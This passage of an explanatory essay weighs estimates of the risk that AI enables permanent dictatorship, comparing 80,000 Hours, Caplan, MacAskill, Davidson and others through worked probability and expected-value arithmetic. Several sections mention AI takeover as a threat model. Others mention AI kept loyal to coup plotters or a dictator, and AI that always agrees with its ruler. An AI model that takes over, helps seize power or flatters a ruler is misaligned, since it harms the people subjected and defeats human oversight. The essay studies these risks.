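| MacAskill | About a third | The expected fall this century in the variance of the future's value |

The last two estimates, by Finnveden and his co-authors, concern only whether extreme stability is feasible, whatever a society might use it for, and are not forecasts of dictatorship.

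MacAskill's figure, from his Forethought essay, describes how much of the long-run future this century will settle, measured by the fall in variance, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal probability. If the variance fell by a third, an observer at the end of the century could be about 79 percent sure which was coming. MacAskill attributes most of the expected fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, but these include lasting institutions, both good and bad.

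Caplan's 2008 estimate of 5 percent depends heavily on how many countries there are. He lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He must therefore have put the chance of a single world state at no more than 20 percent, because a quarter of anything higher would exceed 5 percent. If AGI let a regime keep its elite loyal despite richer neighbours, 0.1 percent would be too low for a world of many countries.

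### Rebuilding the 80,000 Hours estimate

The later profile multiplies three probabilities: 25 percent that technology makes entrenchment possible, 25 percent that a leader or group tries it, and 5 percent that the attempt succeeds.

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0031, or about 1 in 320

The earlier version put the chance that an AI system would give its owner a decisive edge at 10 percent, the chance that the first state to have it would be, or become, totalitarian at 3 percent, and the chance that this state could entrench itself permanently at 1 percent. Multiplied together, these give 0.003 percent, about a hundredth of the later figure. Part of the gap arises because the two versions divide up the problem differently. The rest reflects how little evidence there is for estimating any of these numbers.

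The first factor in the later version, 25 percent, looks low. MacAskill cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 90 percent. Anyone who accepts both those forecasts and the argument that AGI would make lock-in feasible should choose a much higher figure.

The second factor looks low too. Rulers have often tried to destroy rival beliefs permanently. MacAskill's examples include Stalin's purges and the Albigensian Crusade, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 members of a Christian sect in southern France. If 20 leaders had the necessary technology and each independently had a 10 percent chance of trying to use it, the chance that at least one tried would be 88 percent.

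The third factor is the hardest to judge. 80,000 Hours gives it a low estimate partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. But this factor also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which some kinds of entrenchment don't need. For example, in one of the profile's own scenarios, the government of a large country buys, copies or steals the technology and uses it only at home.

| Assumptions | Technically possible | Someone tries | Attempt succeeds | Overall risk |
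|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' figures | 25 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Technology more likely | 75 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Attempt more likely | 25 percent | 90 percent | 5 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Both more likely | 75 percent | 90 percent | 5 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Both, with strong resistance | 75 percent | 90 percent | 1 percent | 0.7 percent |
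| Both, with weak resistance | 75 percent | 90 percent | 20 percent | 13.5 percent |

Reasonable changes to the first two factors raise the result about elevenfold, to 1 in 30. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about whether an attempt would succeed. History provides the least evidence on this question because nobody has tried with transformative AI.

### Would other countries resist?

80,000 Hours argues that a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else, so most countries have a strong incentive to prevent one. It notes that NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, some of which could count as spending to prevent this.

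Althaus replies that autocracies often help one another. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did, and he sees a loose alliance today between Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. He estimates that autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world's output. If they kept that share and never reformed, a coalition of them might control a similar share of humanity's future. Other countries might tolerate this because they respected national sovereignty or wanted to avoid a war.

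His criticism is a good reason not to rely on universal resistance. But autocrats also betray each other, as Hitler did when he invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a pact with Stalin. Today's shares of output are a poor guide to a world transformed by AI, where one country might grow much faster than the rest.

Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of the future, so he and 80,000 Hours disagree less than it appears from their numbers. A one in 30,000 chance of ruling the whole world forever is compatible with a much larger chance of ruling a fifth of it.

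The word "totalitarian" also narrows what the estimates cover. A reader of *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum version of the profile, pointed out that the definition might exclude a state that gave some freedoms to millions of people while mistreating 95 percent of humanity. Such a regime would still be a disaster if it were permanent.

### Why permanence raises the stakes

Expected-value reasoning multiplies how bad an outcome would be by its probability. For example, one dictatorship might have a 10 percent chance of happening and last 50 years, while another, equally cruel and ruling the same number of people, might have a 0.3 percent chance and last 10,000 years.

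- 0.10 × 50 = 5 expected years of dictatorship
- 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 expected years of dictatorship

The second danger is much less likely but six times as bad in expectation. If it lasted only 1,000 years, its expected loss would fall to 3 years and the first danger would matter more. *Until the stars burn out*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point on a far larger scale, arguing that if a lock-in will probably end sooner, unlikely but terrible outcomes deserve less emphasis relative to more likely ones.

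The calculation counts people in the distant future as much as people alive now. Somebody who cared only about people alive now would count at most a lifetime of the longer dictatorship, perhaps 80 years. Its expected harm would then be equivalent to about a quarter of a year of dictatorship, and the shorter but more likely dictatorship would be far more worrying.

On AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups below AI takeover in importance but above terrorism using AI-designed diseases, because he found it easier to imagine a coup having completely lasting effects. He reasoned that many people want power, whereas very few want everyone to die. He said he had not thought about the comparison in depth.

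#### When a dictatorship is an existential catastrophe

Ord groups an inescapable dictatorship with extinction because both could destroy humanity's chance of a good future. In a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, he explains that such a regime qualifies if entering it closes off "almost all our potential for a worthy future". It need not last millions of years or be impossible to escape. A dictatorship that lasted until an asteroid destroyed humanity would qualify, however soon the asteroid came.

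Ord would call the regime a dark age if it ended and left humanity's prospects intact, so a 500-year world dictatorship could be near-permanent without being an existential catastrophe. If humanity then flourished for a million years, the dictatorship would have lasted 0.05 percent as long. But with a steady population of eight billion and lives of 80 years, about 50 billion people would have lived under it. Ord's distinction matters less to someone who gives those people great weight than to someone comparing humanity's possible futures as a whole.

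The regime's strength matters too. Davidson points out that someone concerned only with the very long term might worry less about a permanent dictatorship in a weak country, because it would control little of the future. He also describes a humanitarian view that such a dictatorship would be awful for the people living there. The dictator might survive by making a deal with the United States, even if the United States were much stronger.

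### Could it be worse than extinction?

80,000 Hours thinks stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, because millions or billions of people would be trapped with very little hope of improvement. Whether it would be worse depends mainly on how well those people lived. If most of them had lives worth living, their survival would be better than extinction, even though they had lost their freedom and humanity had lost a much better future. Althaus thinks most people in China are probably doing fairly well, leaving aside groups such as political prisoners and the Uyghurs.

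A small chance of extreme cruelty could still make dictatorship worse on average. Give extinction a value of 0 and a flourishing free world a value of 100. Suppose nine permanent dictatorships in ten would be worth 20, because life under them was tolerable, and the tenth would be worth −300:

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−300) = −12

With these invented numbers, a typical dictatorship is better than extinction, but the average across all dictatorships is worse. If fewer than one in 16 were of the most cruel kind, the average would also be better than extinction.

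Rulers who would deliberately inflict suffering might not be rare. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people who seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or psychopathic, and that humans may do terrible things out of sadism or revenge. He tentatively concludes that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Althaus worries about ideologies that treat the suffering of unbelievers as good. In his pilot survey, 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that people should create hell to punish sinners if it did not exist. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it, but only the ruler's beliefs would matter in a dictatorship.

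The number of rulers could also matter. Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be less bad than rule by one, because a group would bring more moral views, could compromise, and would give any one psychopath less influence.

Artificial minds could greatly increase the harm in the worst cases. 80,000 Hours warns that if AI systems can suffer, a regime might exploit huge numbers of them. It could also reset simulated people to an earlier state whenever its leaders began to lose control. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, so including them makes the comparison much more uncertain.

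#### Extinction may not leave the world empty

MacAskill argues that extinction would be less final than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50 percent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Using 50 percent for both, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is:

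0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent

If whatever replaced humanity were just as good, preventing extinction would be only a quarter as valuable as it first appears. A dictatorship that controlled the Earth and nearby space might keep out any replacement, so in this respect it could do more lasting damage than extinction. But another species would probably need millions of years to evolve, and MacAskill's probabilities can't be tested. They are a poor reason to fear extinction less, given that extinction would kill everyone alive.

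### Do long-run effects wash out?

Many rulers have expected their work to last and been wrong. Critics of long-term thinking conclude that almost everything people do now will stop mattering as later events overwhelm it. If a political arrangement faces a constant risk of collapse, even a low one, it will almost certainly disappear eventually.

MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually settles in one slot. If AI removed most of the forces that brought down past regimes, the risk of collapse would fall instead of staying constant.

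He also thinks many people apply the objection inconsistently. They say nobody can predictably improve the distant future except by preventing extinction, yet they consider it important to prevent AI takeover. AI that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so to think a takeover would be bad in the long run, they must believe that one kind of civilisation can be predictably worse than another for a very long time. That makes it hard for them to dismiss the same claim about a permanent human dictatorship.

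This shows that an appeal to history is not enough to support the objection. Whether the world will soon settle into a permanent state still depends on AI reaching abilities it does not yet have. The objection also doesn't address worries about the next few centuries, since a dictatorship can ruin billions of lives long before its effects fade.

### Should small probabilities drive decisions?

Caplan does not worry about his own 5 percent estimate. He argues on Econlib that a risk can be worth studying without being worth fearing. If a life is worth $10 million, a one in a million risk of death to each of seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. A book chapter with a one in a million chance of eliminating that risk would be worth $70,000. But he thinks no sensible person worries about a one in a million threat to their own life.

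Most estimates of the chance of permanent dictatorship are far higher than one in a million. Even 0.3 percent is about 3,000 times as high. The objection is stronger against arguments that multiply a minute probability by trillions of years, because that method could make almost any fear outweigh every ordinary problem. We can take dictatorship seriously without it. Even if we count only the first thousand years, a 0.3 percent chance of permanent world dictatorship carries the same expected harm as three certain years of it.

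Calculations over longer periods also need to account for background risk, meaning all the other dangers that humanity would still face. In the podcast episode *David Thorstad*, the philosopher Thorstad discusses how people overestimate the importance of an existential risk by ignoring background risk. Preventing a dictatorship gains only the free years that humanity would have before another catastrophe ended them. If other catastrophes have a 10 percent chance of doing so each century, humanity can expect about 1,000 free years, and removing a 0.3 percent risk of dictatorship gains about 3 years on average. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a century, humanity can expect about 100,000 free years, and removing the same risk gains about 300.

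Large estimates of what is at stake therefore often assume a "time of perils", in which humanity faces unusual danger now but will be much safer later. That assumption is easier to defend for permanent dictatorship than for most other risks, because technology that could protect a dictatorship from disasters for millions of years could probably protect a free society too. If such technology is impossible, humanity has less to lose, and dictators cannot rule for ever either. A free society would still face the extra danger of choosing to become a dictatorship.

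### What if the ruler reformed or gave up power?

A ruler whose power is secure might become kinder. In his note on human takeover, Davidson points out that ambitious people often treat others badly to get ahead, and that such a ruler would have less reason to in a world of plenty. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later cede power or reflect carefully on what to do with it.

Even a small yearly chance of reform would add up. If a ruler had a 1 percent chance of giving up power each year, the dictatorship would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a millennium.

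But rulers differ, and the most stubborn would last longest. Suppose one ruler in ten would never reform and the other nine each had that 1 percent annual chance of reforming. After a thousand years, about 10 percent of the dictatorships would remain, nearly all of them run by rulers who would never reform. Althaus thinks some fanatics might regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil and use AI to make the world fit those beliefs.

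AI advisers might not lead a ruler to reform. Davidson suggests in The Cognitive Revolution interview that a dictator could demand AI that always agreed with him, or ignore AI that didn't. The possibility of reform is still a good reason to put the probability of permanent rule well below 100 percent once someone has taken over the world, but it would be reckless to rely on that possibility before a takeover.

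### Seizing power is not the same as keeping it

Davidson's 10 percent is an estimate of the chance of a successful coup, not of permanent rule. He called the number "very made up" on AXRP. He put the chance that somebody powerful would decide to do something egregious at about 40 percent, and the chance that the plan would then work at about 40 percent. Together these give 16 percent, which he treated as roughly 10. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a government could attempt a coup. If each independently had a 16 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 29 percent.

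To turn any of these figures into an estimate of near-permanent rule, we have to multiply it by the chance that the new regime lasts. Davidson's 10 percent would become 0.5 percent if one successful coup in 20 led to centuries of rule, and 5 percent if half did. Davidson finds it easy to imagine the plotters keeping control, but that doesn't show how likely it is, and past rulers who illegally increased their power usually lost it within a couple of decades.

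Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require separate evidence for each step towards an existential catastrophe. They count a loss of human control as existential only if people permanently lose any realistic way of restoring it. This standard would exclude a dictatorship that a later generation could overthrow, even if it lasted for decades. They give no probability for an existential catastrophe.

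80,000 Hours' rankings reflect the same distinction. In her profile for the organisation, Hadshar places extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, while the organisation ranks stable totalitarianism somewhat lower. A small group is more likely to gain extreme power than to keep it for ever, and gaining it would be dangerous enough to deserve attention even if the group later lost it.

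The chance of a coup matters less in countries that are already autocratic. Davidson thinks the leaders of China and Russia have in effect completed the first half of the process, and calls it worryingly likely that they could use loyal AI to complete the second. An estimate for the United States alone therefore leaves out the rulers who are closest to finishing the process.

### What remains without lock-in

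Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in human history because AI might automate science and cause explosive technological progress. Lock-in would raise the stakes by making the results last for billions of years. In one post, he named lock-in as a weak point in his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

He thought technology could remove most causes of political change, but he was less sure it could remove competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside.

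That left him with three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock their societies into whatever form they liked, competition might fill the galaxy with hard-working and aggressive beings, or the future might stay open. An open future might need deliberate protection, because an open society could choose lock-in at any time, and a few years under a government that wanted lock-in could be enough to make it indefinite. If an open society had a 0.1 percent chance of choosing lock-in each year, it would have about a 63 percent chance of doing so within a thousand years.

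Karnofsky thinks most of his argument would hold even if lock-in is impossible, because this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He considers doubts about lock-in a less important weakness in his argument than doubts about whether AI will transform the world quickly, or at all.

AI-enabled dictatorship would still be worth fearing if it weren't permanent, though the stakes would be lower. 80,000 Hours estimates that totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps more than 100 million. None of those regimes was permanent. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of its people.
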